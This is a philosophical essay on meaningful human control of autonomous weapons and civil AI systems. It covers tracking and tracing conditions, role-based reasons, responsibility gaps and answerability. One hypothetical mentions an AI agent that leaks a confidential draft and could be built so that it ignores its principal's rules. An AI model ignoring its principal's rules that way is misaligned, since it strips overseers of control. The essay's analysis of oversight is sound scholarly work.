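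If the weapon has to track the commander's motivating reasons, it meets the tracking condition, and the 2018 verdict stands. If it has to track normative reasons, it doesn't meet the condition, because the presence of civilians counts against a strike whether or not she cares about them, and the weapon would strike anyway. On this reading, the attack wasn't under meaningful human control.

But the commander is obviously to blame for the attack, and meaningful human control is supposed to keep humans responsible. One way to resolve this is to consider the commander and the weapon together. Guidance control doesn't require people to act on good reasons every time, or no wrongdoer would ever be responsible. The commander knows the law, and presumably she would have held fire if her own soldiers had been in the target area. The process that led to the launch could therefore respond to good reasons,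 although she disregarded them. After the launch, only the weapon was choosing targets, and nothing in it responded to the presence of civilians. She controlled the launch but not the individual strikes, and she is culpable because she launched a weapon she knew would behave this way. Judging the launch and the strikes separately seems more accurate than giving a single verdict on the whole attack.

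The normative reading also depends on where normative reasons come from, which is disputed. Reason internalists hold that they always depend in some way on a person's motivations. On a strict version, a commander who cares nothing for civilians has no reason to spare them. The weapon then doesn't fail to track any of her reasons, which leads back to the 2018 verdict. Other internalists tie her reasons to the motivations she would have under idealised conditions. Veluwenkamp points out that on their view it would still be a mistake for a system to track what people actually want. Many philosophers find the strict version hard to believe, but anyone who sets it aside for that reason takes a position in moral philosophy to decide whether a weapon was under control.

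### When a reason belongs to everyone

The normative reading creates another difficulty. An agent-relative reason belongs to a particular agent. If I have a reason to visit a woman in hospital because she is *my* mother, you do not share that reason. An agent-neutral reason applies to anybody in the same circumstances. If the reason for the visit is that it would make somebody happy, it applies equally to anyone whose visit would produce as much happiness. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many of their opponents disagree and hold, for example, that I have a special reason not to steal, even if my stealing would prevent two thefts by other people.

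Veluwenkamp uses this distinction to argue that the account of meaningful human control conflicts with a whole family of moral theories. His argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a socio-technical system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

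He concludes that the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

For the first premise, Veluwenkamp returns to Sparrow's worry about war crimes, which contains two problems. Nobody may be responsible, or somebody may be responsible without our being able to tell who. Suppose a weapon counted as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. That is an admirable goal, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the definition would give us no way to find the person who should answer for it. He adds that control would matter even without responsibility gaps, since the *right* person should have it.

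The second premise is based on what supporters of the account have written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the holders of reasons shows which agents are, or could be, in control. The idea is attractive because it can connect a person to an outcome without a direct causal link.

To see why the third premise is plausible, suppose that utilitarianism is true and a child runs in front of an automated car. The child's safety gives the operator and the designer the same reason to want the car to stop. If the car stops, it has responded to a reason they share. No set of reasons belongs to the operator alone, so the car's responsiveness cannot show that the operator was the one in control.

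The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone, so a critic who rejects only the first must still accept it. The first premise explains why the second is hard to give up. Even a utilitarian can say that the operator and the designer should do different things, because the operator can press the brake and the designer, sitting at home, cannot. This doesn't refute the third premise, because to distinguish them this way we have to know what position each occupies, and we can't learn that from the reason to which the car responded.

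Veluwenkamp sees three ways forward. Defenders of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then anyone with consequentialist views, including many people who aren't philosophers, would have to reject their definition of control. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are mental states, but then they would need a justification for the tracking condition that doesn't rely on the theory of individual responsibility. He prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the right reasons and the right facts, whoever has them, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

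This handles the commander's case well. Her weapon fails the tracking condition, but she meets the tracing condition, so she is responsible for an attack with a defective system. It also allows someone to be fully responsible for a system that isn't under meaningful human control, which weakens the connection between responsibility and control.

Veluwenkamp's preferred option also has a practical problem. Suppose a safety engineer understands exactly what a system will do, knows that people may blame her for it, and argues against using it, but a manager overrules her. If tracing requires only a human with the right understanding, the engineer may meet the condition better than the manager does. Yet we would mainly blame the manager, because the system served his aims and her objections changed nothing. The two differ in whose reasons guided the system, and that option leaves this information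 out. A more elaborate tracing condition could perhaps restore it.

### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues agree with Veluwenkamp that tracking concerns normative reasons, but they think it can still help to assign responsibility. Their example is the head of a research group who delegates her correspondence to an AI agent. She has a reason to protect unpublished work because her institution has a confidentiality policy, and a reason to make time for students because she supervises them. These obligations come with her roles, whether or not she feels moved by them. She draws on these roles when she specifies in advance the norms that the AI agent must follow, so the reasons are "agent-relative by construction". They argue that this holds even if confidentiality ultimately matters for reasons that anyone would share.

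Suppose that two universities have the same confidentiality policy and one of them tightens it. An AI agent that tracks the reasons of a group leader at that university should change its behaviour, and an agent working for her counterpart at the other university should not. This test would show whose role-based reasons each agent follows, which the example of the child in the road could not. A utilitarian might object that the role changes nothing fundamental, since everyone has a reason to prevent the harm that leaks do and the role merely assigns some of that work to the group leader. But that assignment may be all we need, and we could run the test without settling whether utilitarianism is true.

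Even when the reasons are all hers, they don't always determine what the agent should do. A student may urgently need her time on the day a funder expects a report, and both demands come from her own roles. Her own standard of confidentiality may also be stricter than her institution's. Baum and colleagues say that she then has to choose which standard the agent should follow, and that she may not notice this choice until she reviews what the agent has done.

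The reply is harder to defend when people dispute the role itself. Suppose a minister dismisses the director of a benefits agency and appoints a replacement. The director refuses to leave because she says only parliament can dismiss her, and a court will need three months to decide. Meanwhile, an AI agent runs the agency's payments according to the norms of the director's role. Both women would keep files confidential and pay undisputed claims. But the replacement wants to suspend payments to 5,000 people suspected of fraud, and the original director believes her role forbids suspending anyone's payments before a hearing.

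The AI agent would make most of its decisions the same way whichever of them was the director, so its behaviour can't show which of them is in control. For the 5,000, it has to follow one or the other. If the technical staff give the replacement the access codes, they treat her reasons as the director's before the court has decided whether they are. If they leave the codes where they are, they treat the original director's reasons that way instead. Allowing no new suspensions until the ruling wouldn't be neutral either, because it would give the original director everything she wants for three months.

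Suppose the replacement gets the codes, suspends the payments, and then loses in court. She never held the role, so the reasons that came with it were never hers. She is still responsible for the suspensions, because she ordered them and the system carried them out. In this case the motivating reading, rather than the role, identifies the right person.

Baum and colleagues say their answer covers only cases where a principal has a role, so none of this refutes them. They also set aside systems that have several principals or whose principal is an institution. Those limits are reasonable for an AI secretary, but they exclude most of what governments do. A government has many principals who disagree, and in the worst case, such as when a ruler has seized power, they disagree about who the government is.

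### One claim, four decisions

A case from the claims office shows that the amount a system should pay can depend on whose reasons it must track. A benefit pays £400 a month. A woman applies for it six months after falling ill, having spent three of those months in hospital. The statute entitles late applicants who were in hospital to exactly one month of arrears. The minister has overspent the budget and instructed the office to pay no arrears this year. The official who has read the file thinks arrears should cover the whole hospital stay. The woman asks for all six months.

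| The system follows | Arrears paid | Who controls the payment | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute | £400 | The legislature | The minister needs a new law to change the amount |
| The minister's instruction | £0 | The minister | The statute has no effect |
| The official's judgement | £1,200 | The official | Another official might pay a different amount |
| The citizen's claim | £2,400 | The claimant | Claimants set their own payments |

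All four are human reasons, so a system could follow any of them and satisfy the one explicit constraint in the 2018 definition. Only the word "relevant" could exclude some of them. The claimant therefore learns very little from being told that the system is under human control. She needs to know which humans control it and whether they are entitled to.

The amount paid doesn't show who is in control either. If the system pays £400, it may be following the statute, or the minister may have quietly told the office to pay everyone for one month. To find out, the office could run the claim again with the statutory limit changed to two months and see whether the payment rises to £800. It could then restore the limit, remove the minister's instruction and see whether the payment changes.

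These tests may also show that control is shared. If the statute had allowed "reasonable arrears", a system that followed the official's judgement would also be following the legislature, because the legislature would have chosen to leave the amount to officials. The official would control the payment within a range controlled by the legislature.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample rule gives £400. The statute is more distal than the minister's instruction or the official's judgement, so it overrides both, which here matches the ordinary legal order. The woman's claim is harder to place. As a request for money in one case, it is proximal, and the statute overrides it. If she can invoke a constitutional right to a minimum income, her claim rests on something more distal than the statute and could win. But the minister can likewise appeal to the value of being careful with public money. Values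 are more distal than statutes, so the rule would let this one override the statute, and she would receive nothing. Few courts would accept this. A statute binds a minister because the constitution gives the legislature the power to decide, even if the minister's reason is more general.

On the normative reading, the system should respond to whatever really counts for and against paying, including the woman's illness, her need for money, fairness to other claimants and the fact that a valid statute sets a limit. Someone who gives great weight to the rule of law will say £400, and someone who cares mainly about hardship may say £1,200. Suppose the second person is right and the system pays £1,200 because of the woman's need. This matches the official's view, but the system would have paid the same amount if the official had changed her mind. The woman receives the right amount, but neither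 she, the official, the minister nor the legislature could have changed it by deciding differently. Whoever configured the system to put need first would have had more control over the payment than any of them.

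## What a human must understand for outcomes to trace back

Whoever configured the claims system to put need first had more control over the payment than the minister or the legislature, and may never have realised it. Unwitting control would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires understanding. The term "tracing" comes from an older kind of case, in which a person's responsibility for an accident traces back to something they did earlier.

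### The drunk driver

Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) matches each condition with an excuse. A kleptomaniac with a literally irresistible urge to steal can say "I couldn't help it". Dan, who mentions Kevin's surprise party to Kevin because nobody told him it was a surprise, can say that he didn't know.

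Dan then gets drunk at the party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By that time his reflexes are too slow to avoid the accident, but this lack of control doesn't excuse him as it does the kleptomaniac. He controlled whether to get drunk, and everybody knows that alcohol impairs driving, so his responsibility traces back to the drinking.

Tracing works here because Dan had control and knowledge at the earlier time. If somebody had slipped a drug into his tea, he would have had no control over becoming impaired. *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) mentions a motorist whose judgement suffers from an unknown side effect of a new medicine. The motorist chose to take the medicine but couldn't have known that it would have this effect.

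All these cases concern one person at two different times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need to extend the idea to many people with machines between them. They cite a case in which a captain tells a visitor named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Jim makes the final choice, but in Frances Kamm's analysis responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. A machine's designer can also set up choices for its users.

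### Two kinds of understanding in one person

The 2018 condition requires at least one human, somewhere in the system's design or use, who meets both of these requirements:

1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

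The second requirement adapts the idea of ownership in guidance control. The same person has to meet both requirements at the same time.

In Dan's case, we look for the earlier choice only after the accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the right person in place before anything goes wrong. They write that tracing ensures there are always individuals who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, so it is more than a way of finding someone to blame.

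An audit trail alone therefore doesn't meet the tracing condition. A log might record when a weapon fired, which software version it was running, and which colonel authorized the strike. But if she didn't know that the weapon could mistake a tractor for a tank, and had no means of finding out, the strike doesn't trace back to her understanding of the weapon. Naming her in advance as the responsible officer doesn't change this, although it may give her a motive to learn.

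Official procedures have the same weakness. Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control. In reply, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. It includes how the weapon compares with one that humans operate, whether it can operate within the law on the particular battlefield, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A busy general could complete every step of the procedure without being able to answer any of these questions. People who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, even if their legal duties stay the same.

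### The pilot who should have checked

Modern aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from other planes. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, but may override it, for example, when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. A pilot who discovers at that moment that the override doesn't work as expected can do very little.

Van den Hoven argues that pilots must check before flying whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else inspect it. He treats this as a responsibility to find out whether they can meet their other responsibilities. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and then can't avoid a collision, may be responsible for it, much as Dan is responsible for hitting the pedestrian.

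But pilots cannot check everything, so they have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Suppose an update changes the override, so that pulling the controls no longer works unless the pilot also presses a switch. In an emergency the pilot only pulls, and the planes collide. Responsibility depends on why the pilot did not know about the switch, even if the pilot's actions in the last few seconds are the same. If the airline explained the change in a briefing that the pilot skipped, responsibility traces back to the pilot. If the airline left it out of the briefing, responsibility traces back to the people who prepared the briefing. If the manufacturer never told the airline, responsibility traces back to the manufacturer's staff.

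Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must make such checks possible and not unduly difficult. The pilot must also be free to act on the result. Otherwise, most of the responsibility moves to whoever gave the order, as it did when the safety engineer's manager overruled her.

### When the understanding is divided

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry most about a responsibility gap in which nobody intends to misuse a weapon and its makers know its limits well. The programmers don't feel responsible for how the weapon is used because they assume commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that role, but they have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do.

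| | Understand the weapon's limits | Understand that others may hold them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commanders | No | Yes |

Both kinds of understanding exist, but nobody has both, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control. Either group could fix this by gaining the understanding it lacks. It would usually be better to train the commanders, because they know where and when they will use the weapon, and a programmer would not know this even with a strong sense of responsibility.

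The definition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand". The programmers in this example are intelligent adults who helped build a weapon, so they could surely work out that others might blame them. If blaming them would be legitimate, they seem to meet both requirements, and there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a gap because they consider what the programmers actually feel, which is a stricter test than the one in their definition.

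The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a similar question about blame in general, whether people must actually be aware that they are doing wrong or whether the capacity for awareness could be enough. The capacity often does seem to be enough. We blame the pilot who skipped the briefing because the pilot was in a position to learn about the switch. But being in that position didn't prevent the collision. If the tracing condition is supposed to ensure that somebody can step in beforehand, "in the position to understand" is too weak, and at least one person should actually understand the system when people start to use it. The weaker wording may still be right for deciding who is responsible when nobody understood the system.

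### How much one person must know

In 2018, the United Nations' group of experts on autonomous weapons discussed what an operator would need to know. According to its report, quoted in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), operators should know the weapon's characteristics, have assurance that it suits the environment, and have "sufficient and reliable information" to make conscious decisions and obey the law. This wording doesn't specify how much information is sufficient, but it usefully requires the information to be reliable.

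Devitt shows why with the example of a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building. Her data feed, which has been accurate until now, shows civilians walking past. The enemy has taken over the feed and planted a false picture, but by chance there are civilians there. Like the viewer of the Wimbledon final, she has a true belief but not knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if no civilians had been there.

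Beliefs about the weapon itself can be true by luck too. A commander might conclude from the manual for a different model that her weapon recognises ambulances. Even if she is right, she would still believe it after an update removed the feature. She needs a source of information from which she would learn about the update.

The person to whom outcomes trace back doesn't need to know how the software works in detail. Pilots can use a collision-avoidance system properly without being able to reproduce its calculations, as long as they know what it will do, when it is likely to fail and how to override it. An engineer who can explain how a weapon was trained but has never asked how it responds to tractors understands less of what matters. A reasonable minimum is being able to say which uses of the system to refuse, and why. That will be hard to meet when people value a system because it finds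 strategies no human can follow.

Somebody might understand only that a machine is unpredictable. If she releases it in a crowded street, she is responsible for the consequences, just as a person who decides by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. She arguably meets the tracing condition, because she knows the most important fact about the machine. The machine would still fail the tracking condition, so meeting the tracing condition doesn't make it acceptable to release machines that nobody can predict.

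### Could a group understand on everyone's behalf?

Together, the programmers and commanders in the table have all the understanding that the tracing condition requires. One might therefore say that the army understands its weapon, even if no single soldier or engineer does. Companies and armies know how to do many things that no member could do alone, and courts order companies to pay for harm without finding one employee who understood everything.

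When knowledge is split among several people, nobody may put it together. Imagine that an engineer knows a weapon's camera fails in frost, a weather officer knows there will be frost tonight, and a commander knows she will have to answer for any mistaken strike. Between them they know enough to call off the attack, but nobody will do so unless they talk to each other. The army might pay compensation afterwards, but that wouldn't make it better at preventing the strike.

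But requiring one person to know everything the others know would be too strict. Even the pilot depends on other people's expertise, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept as unavoidable. The commander could meet the condition if she knew that cold could be a problem, could get answers from the engineer and the weather officer in time, and had the authority to call off the attack. Most of the detailed understanding would be spread across the group, but she would understand enough to use it.

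Some organisations may be too large or too secretive for anybody to be in her position. They could still appoint a coordinator and put that person's name on every decision, but if the coordinator couldn't get clear, honest answers from the engineers, this would only be another way of choosing someone to blame. It would be better to use the system for fewer purposes, until somebody could understand each of them well enough.

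### Jeff the Jerk

In the cases so far, the people involved could have learned what they needed to know. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, describes cases in which people seem responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen at any suitable earlier time. The most discussed of these is the case of Jeff the Jerk.

In an example from Vargas, Jeff is a middle-aged manager who is rude and insensitive when he tells a group of long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. He can no longer control his rudeness. At 15, he noticed that jerks seemed to do well with girls and decided to become more like them, and within a school year he was a complete jerk. Most people would say that Jeff is responsible for how he treated the employees. If he can't control himself now, his responsibility has to trace back to his decision at 15. But no boy of 15 could be expected to foresee that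 a plan to attract girls would lead to cruelty towards employees decades later.

Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise what we require people to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control, since a bad habit isn't an irresistible urge. Even if he has, they argue, whether he is responsible depends on how we describe the outcome. Young Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire these employees on this day in this manner, or even that he would fire anybody, but he could have foreseen that if he became a jerk he would treat some people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough. The drunk driver case supports their view, because Dan didn't need to know which pedestrian he would hit to be responsible for hitting one.

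Vargas had anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that young Jeff thinks he is only becoming "cool". Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected to treat people badly, and that thinking it cool to be a jerk is no excuse. This is a little quick, because the changed story puts in doubt whether a boy who saw only the attractive side of his plan should have expected the rest. Their main point still holds, and Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also argues that a closer look at the epistemic condition makes tracing much less problematic.

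Shabo accepts that their reply may work for Jeff, but points out that it depends on Jeff having decided to become a certain kind of person. Many people acquire a bad character through years of free choices, without a turning point at which the risk should have been obvious to them. Shabo suggests that they may be blameworthy for the cumulative effect even though they couldn't have foreseen it at any particular time. He tentatively proposes keeping the foresight requirement for cases like drunk driving and dropping it for the gradual formation of character.

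### Designing systems that keep learning

Machines that learn in use raise the same problem for their designers. Nobody could have foreseen that Matthias's adaptive lifts would make one executive wait half an hour before an important meeting, but anyone who installs lifts that experiment with their own rules can foresee that somebody will sometimes wait too long. If foreseeing the outcome under a coarser description is enough for Jeff, it should be enough here, and Matthias's responsibility gap is much smaller than it seemed.

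The reply needs a limit, because any outcome is foreseeable if it is described coarsely enough. The designer of any product, even a ladder, can foresee that it may one day harm somebody. One limit is to require a description specific enough to suggest a precaution. A designer who foresees only that lifts "may do harm" can prevent it only by not building them, but one who foresees that they may leave somebody waiting too long can set a maximum waiting time, after which a lift has to come whatever the software has learned.

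Designers may also have to find out which descriptions apply. In another of Vargas's cases, Paulina takes her two-year-old son to a park on her first visit to Florida and freezes in terror when an alligator approaches him. Fischer and Tognazzini think she isn't responsible for failing to save him if she was truly paralysed. If she is responsible, they say, it is because she didn't look into the local wildlife before the trip. A designer who hasn't asked what errors similar systems tend to make has a weaker excuse than Paulina, because finding this out is part of a designer's job.

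Gradual change is harder to deal with. The AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence in the example from Baum and colleagues also declines meetings for her, each time for a good reason. Over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal.

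A learning system can drift over a much longer period. Suppose a claims system updates itself every week, and over a year its approval rate in one district falls from 60% to 45%, although the claims are much the same. That is about 0.3 percentage points a week, which nobody would notice among the ordinary ups and downs. This looks like one of Shabo's cases, but an office can keep a copy of the original system and compare, which Jeff couldn't do. If it runs the January version and the current version on the same claims at the end of March, the difference will be nearly 4 points, and somebody can ask why.

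Regular comparisons create the turning points that Shabo finds missing from the formation of character. If the office decides not to make them, responsibility for the lost payments would trace back to that decision, because drift is a known risk of systems that learn in use.

Some philosophers would do without tracing. Flummer writes in *In Defense of Tracing* that Matt King explains cases like Dan's by recklessness or negligence alone, while Andrew Khoury denies that people are responsible for the consequences of their actions at all. On King's view, a commander may be reckless in launching a weapon she doesn't understand, whether or not it hits the wrong people. This suits the aim of prevention, since we can criticise her before anyone is hurt. Khoury's view would be harder to explain to a victim's family, who want to know who is responsible for the death as well as who took the risk.

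### Answering without fault

Sometimes a system does harm even though people took every reasonable precaution. The research leader might give her AI agent suitable rules and review its work conscientiously, and it could still expose a colleague's confidential draft through a kind of exchange that nobody had seen before. She would not have been at fault in any earlier choice.

Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it. They adopt strict moral answerability, an account by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. Being answerable means owing an explanation and justification to the people entitled to ask for one, here the colleague whose draft got out. It is strict because she owes this even if she did nothing wrong. She might reply that she acted rightly, that she had a good excuse, that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can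 at least apologise. Blame becomes possible only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has an opportunity to respond to a danger they cannot foresee. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The research leader had no chance to stop this exchange, but she could have taken precautions against leaks beforehand. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks, so she had the opportunity that answerability requires.

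Fischer and Tognazzini seem to disagree with Kiener. They think a woman isn't responsible for forgetting a close friend's birthday despite a calendar entry, an email reminder and a note on her bathroom mirror. Yet in their telling, once she explains to her friend how much care she took, the friend is no longer justified in holding her responsible. Kiener could say that she owed her friend this explanation. The two views differ mainly about whether to call the woman "responsible" before she has explained.

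Strict answerability repairs one weakness of tracing, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular harm or to have been at fault. But it still requires some foresight. The research leader can't take precautions against leaks unless she knows that leaks are possible, so she needs the kind of coarse foresight that Fischer and Tognazzini attribute to young Jeff. If nobody could have imagined that kind of harm, she couldn't have taken precautions against it, and Kiener's reply to Shoemaker fails.

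It can also replace tracing when the question is who must account for an outcome. Baum and colleagues think that the provider of the AI agent may be answerable too, for example if the agent was built in a way that let it ignore the research leader's rules. Both would then be fully answerable, because one party's answerability doesn't reduce the other's. How much compensation each should pay is a separate question. Baum and colleagues set institutional principals aside, so their account doesn't yet cover who answers for an army or a ministry.

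But strict answerability can't replace tracing as a condition of control. A person's role may make her answerable even if she understands very little about the system. If we treat the commanders in the table as individual principals, they would be answerable for a mistaken strike, although none of them knew the weapon's limits. A victim's family could demand an explanation from the commander who ordered it, and she could truthfully say only that she had thought the weapon could tell the difference. That answer would hardly satisfy a public body's duty to give reasons for its decisions, and it would do nothing to prevent another mistaken strike.

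## Why the conditions might apply outside weapons

A commander who cannot explain a mistaken strike seems to be in much the same position as an official who cannot explain a refused claim. If so, the tracking and tracing conditions should be as useful for handling claims as for military operations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven briefly argue for applying the conditions beyond weapons. They think human control and accountability are worth protecting wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake. A road accident, medical treatment or the abuse of personal data can affect someone's life as much as a military operation can.

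### The argument for extension

Their reasoning seems to have three premises:

1. The demand for meaningful human control serves a purpose, which is to avoid unreasonable risks and keep humans responsible for what machines do.
2. That purpose matters wherever a system can affect people's basic rights.
3. Nothing in the tracking and tracing conditions refers to weapons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), who proposed the tracking and tracing conditions, conclude that the conditions also apply to autonomous systems other than weapons, and many researchers have adopted this view. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls the framework "domain neutral" and lists applications to surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and self-driving cars.

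The premises are plausible, but they don't quite establish the conclusion. Civil systems may share a purpose with weapons and still need a different remedy. We want both ladders and aircraft to be safe, but only aircraft need a licensed pilot. The premise about wording is also weaker than it looks, because the two conditions could rely on something that every army has and a hospital or a car company lacks. Similarly, a cake recipe may omit instructions for high altitude because its writer has only baked at sea level, and the cake may collapse in the mountains.

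### What the demand is for

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reported three objections to autonomous weapons behind the demand for meaningful human control. The first is that machines will fail to make the distinctions the laws of war require, so they will commit more wrongs. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human lives or dies, however advanced the machine, a view the Holy See has defended. The third is the responsibility gap.

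The worries about safety and responsibility carry over easily to a car that fails to detect a cyclist. The objection on principle to machines deciding who should die mostly does not apply to cars, because nobody asks a car to make that decision, but it might apply to a hospital program that allocates the last ventilator. The two conditions could not satisfy this objection even for weapons, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a highly autonomous weapon might one day meet both, and someone who objects on principle would still object to that weapon.

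Kozlovski cites Jovana Davidovic's work on the purpose of the demand for meaningful human control, and Scott Robbins's work on its many meanings, as signs that the concept is still vague and contested in law. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Robbins examines the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately. In their account, "meaningful" refers to whatever people need to govern a machine and accept moral accountability for it, and "control" covers many ways of directing it. The phrase is therefore easy to misunderstand. A hospital might buy a system "under meaningful human control" and expect an explanation of every diagnosis, when the supplier meant only that doctors could switch it off.

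In civil uses, meaningful human control can also protect democratic decisions, a purpose that has little to do with safety or blame. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, discuss a proposal to make automated cars drive more like humans so that other road users can predict them more easily. Many humans speed, so the cars would speed too. Mecacci and colleagues object that engineers would then be doing the legislators' job, because the speed limit was set democratically and the public has no control over the engineers. This worry is weaker for weapons, since the people they hit rarely have a vote in the country that uses them.

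### Four ways for responsibility to go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is several problems. Matthias's original gap concerned blame, which they call culpability, and they add three others.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
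| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens of what a public agency decided | A government that relies on a private company's system, which the public can hardly scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

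When an automated car crashes, it can be hard to find anyone to blame. The car's behaviour may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, a software company, another company that supplies the machine learning, data from other drivers, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each of these people and organisations may have a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies have always been able to produce this difficulty without learning machines. It matters because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

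The four responsibility gaps do not apply equally outside weapons. Blame matters wherever a system can do serious harm, and active responsibility is worth having anywhere. The duty to explain oneself matters more in medicine than in war, because a doctor owes the patient an explanation, while an army rarely explains a strike to the people it hits. Public accountability applies to an army or a benefits office, but not in the same way to a private employer.

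Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that designing for meaningful human control could help with all four responsibility gaps, but leave the details to later work. The 2018 conditions alone probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose an engineer understands what a diagnostic program can do and knows that patients may blame her for its mistakes. She satisfies the tracing condition, and the program may also satisfy the tracking condition by responding to good medical reasons. But the doctor still cannot explain the diagnosis, and the patient will never meet the engineer to ask about it.

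### Control gaps

Some philosophers dispute whether responsibility gaps are possible, and Kozlovski mentions a 2023 paper by Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp as an example. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept incoherent and say that it distracts from control gaps. A control gap exists when there is too little human control over a system to make its risk morally acceptable, whether or not we can blame someone for it. In their terms, it arises when an agent's causal control doesn't match the moral control it should have or imitate. For example, a program that can steer a car but can't tell a child from a traffic cone has a lot of causal control but very little moral control.

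*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones: "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Shifting the focus from blame to control lets us identify problems we would miss if we looked only for someone to blame. If a director knowingly sells dangerous cars, for example, there is no responsibility gap because we know whom to blame, but the dangerous cars are still on the road.

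*Artificial agents* weakens the argument for extending the conditions beyond weapons, because it lists meaningful human control as only one of four ways to close a control gap. The others are giving machines moral agency, using safety engineering, and relying on social control. A factory that locks an erratic robot in a cage has dealt with the danger, although the robot responds to nobody's reasons. So showing that a system could threaten people's lives doesn't by itself show that it needs to meet the tracking condition.

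Safety engineering can't replace human control for every purpose. Measures such as a locked cage can prevent injuries, but they don't help a job applicant who wants to know why a program rejected her, or a voter who wants car speeds to be set by law. The case for extending the two conditions may therefore be stronger where people want reasons and a say in the rules than where they only want to avoid injury.

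### What an army already has

The conditions don't refer to weapons, but armies supply four things that make the conditions much easier to use.

An attack has a time, a place and a target, so we know which decision to test for tracking. A program that screens job applicants makes thousands of small decisions, and each rejection may look reasonable even if the program turns away nearly everyone over 50.

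Armies also have a settled body of norms. Soldiers and lawyers seldom dispute that strikes should be proportionate, even when they disagree about whether a particular strike was. These norms partly define "relevant" in the tracking condition before anyone starts to design a weapon.

A military chain of command determines whose orders count, and an investigator can use it to identify whom to question. But on a public road, the pedestrian, the driver and the car's manufacturer don't take orders from one another.

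An army can withdraw a faulty drone, retrain the operators and put the commander on trial, because its officers and courts can work without the drone. An institution that depended on a system for most of its work would find it much harder to switch that system off, even if it had every right to.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were aware of some of this. They say that whether someone is in control depends partly on that person's position in a recognised system of duties, and that control requires suitable social and legal rules. But they don't include these points in the two conditions, so a designer who reads only the definitions could miss them.

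One could also reply that armies are less orderly than this. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports Merel Ekelhof's argument that many people share control over military decisions, often without any direct link to the weapon. That argument is fair, so other institutions may differ from armies only in degree.

Where a civil setting lacks something that armies have, people can try to build it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to work on social practices and institutions as well as on the machine and its surroundings. For a car with assisted cruise control, this would include studying what drivers can realistically supervise and changing how they train and qualify for a licence. Extending the conditions to civil settings therefore looks feasible but difficult, since armies have had centuries to develop their institutions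 and a technology company may have had only a few years.

### Separate lanes and a zebra crossing

Driving has no chain of command, but it has detailed and familiar norms. Calvert thinks driving may have attracted more research on meaningful human control than any other field outside weapons.

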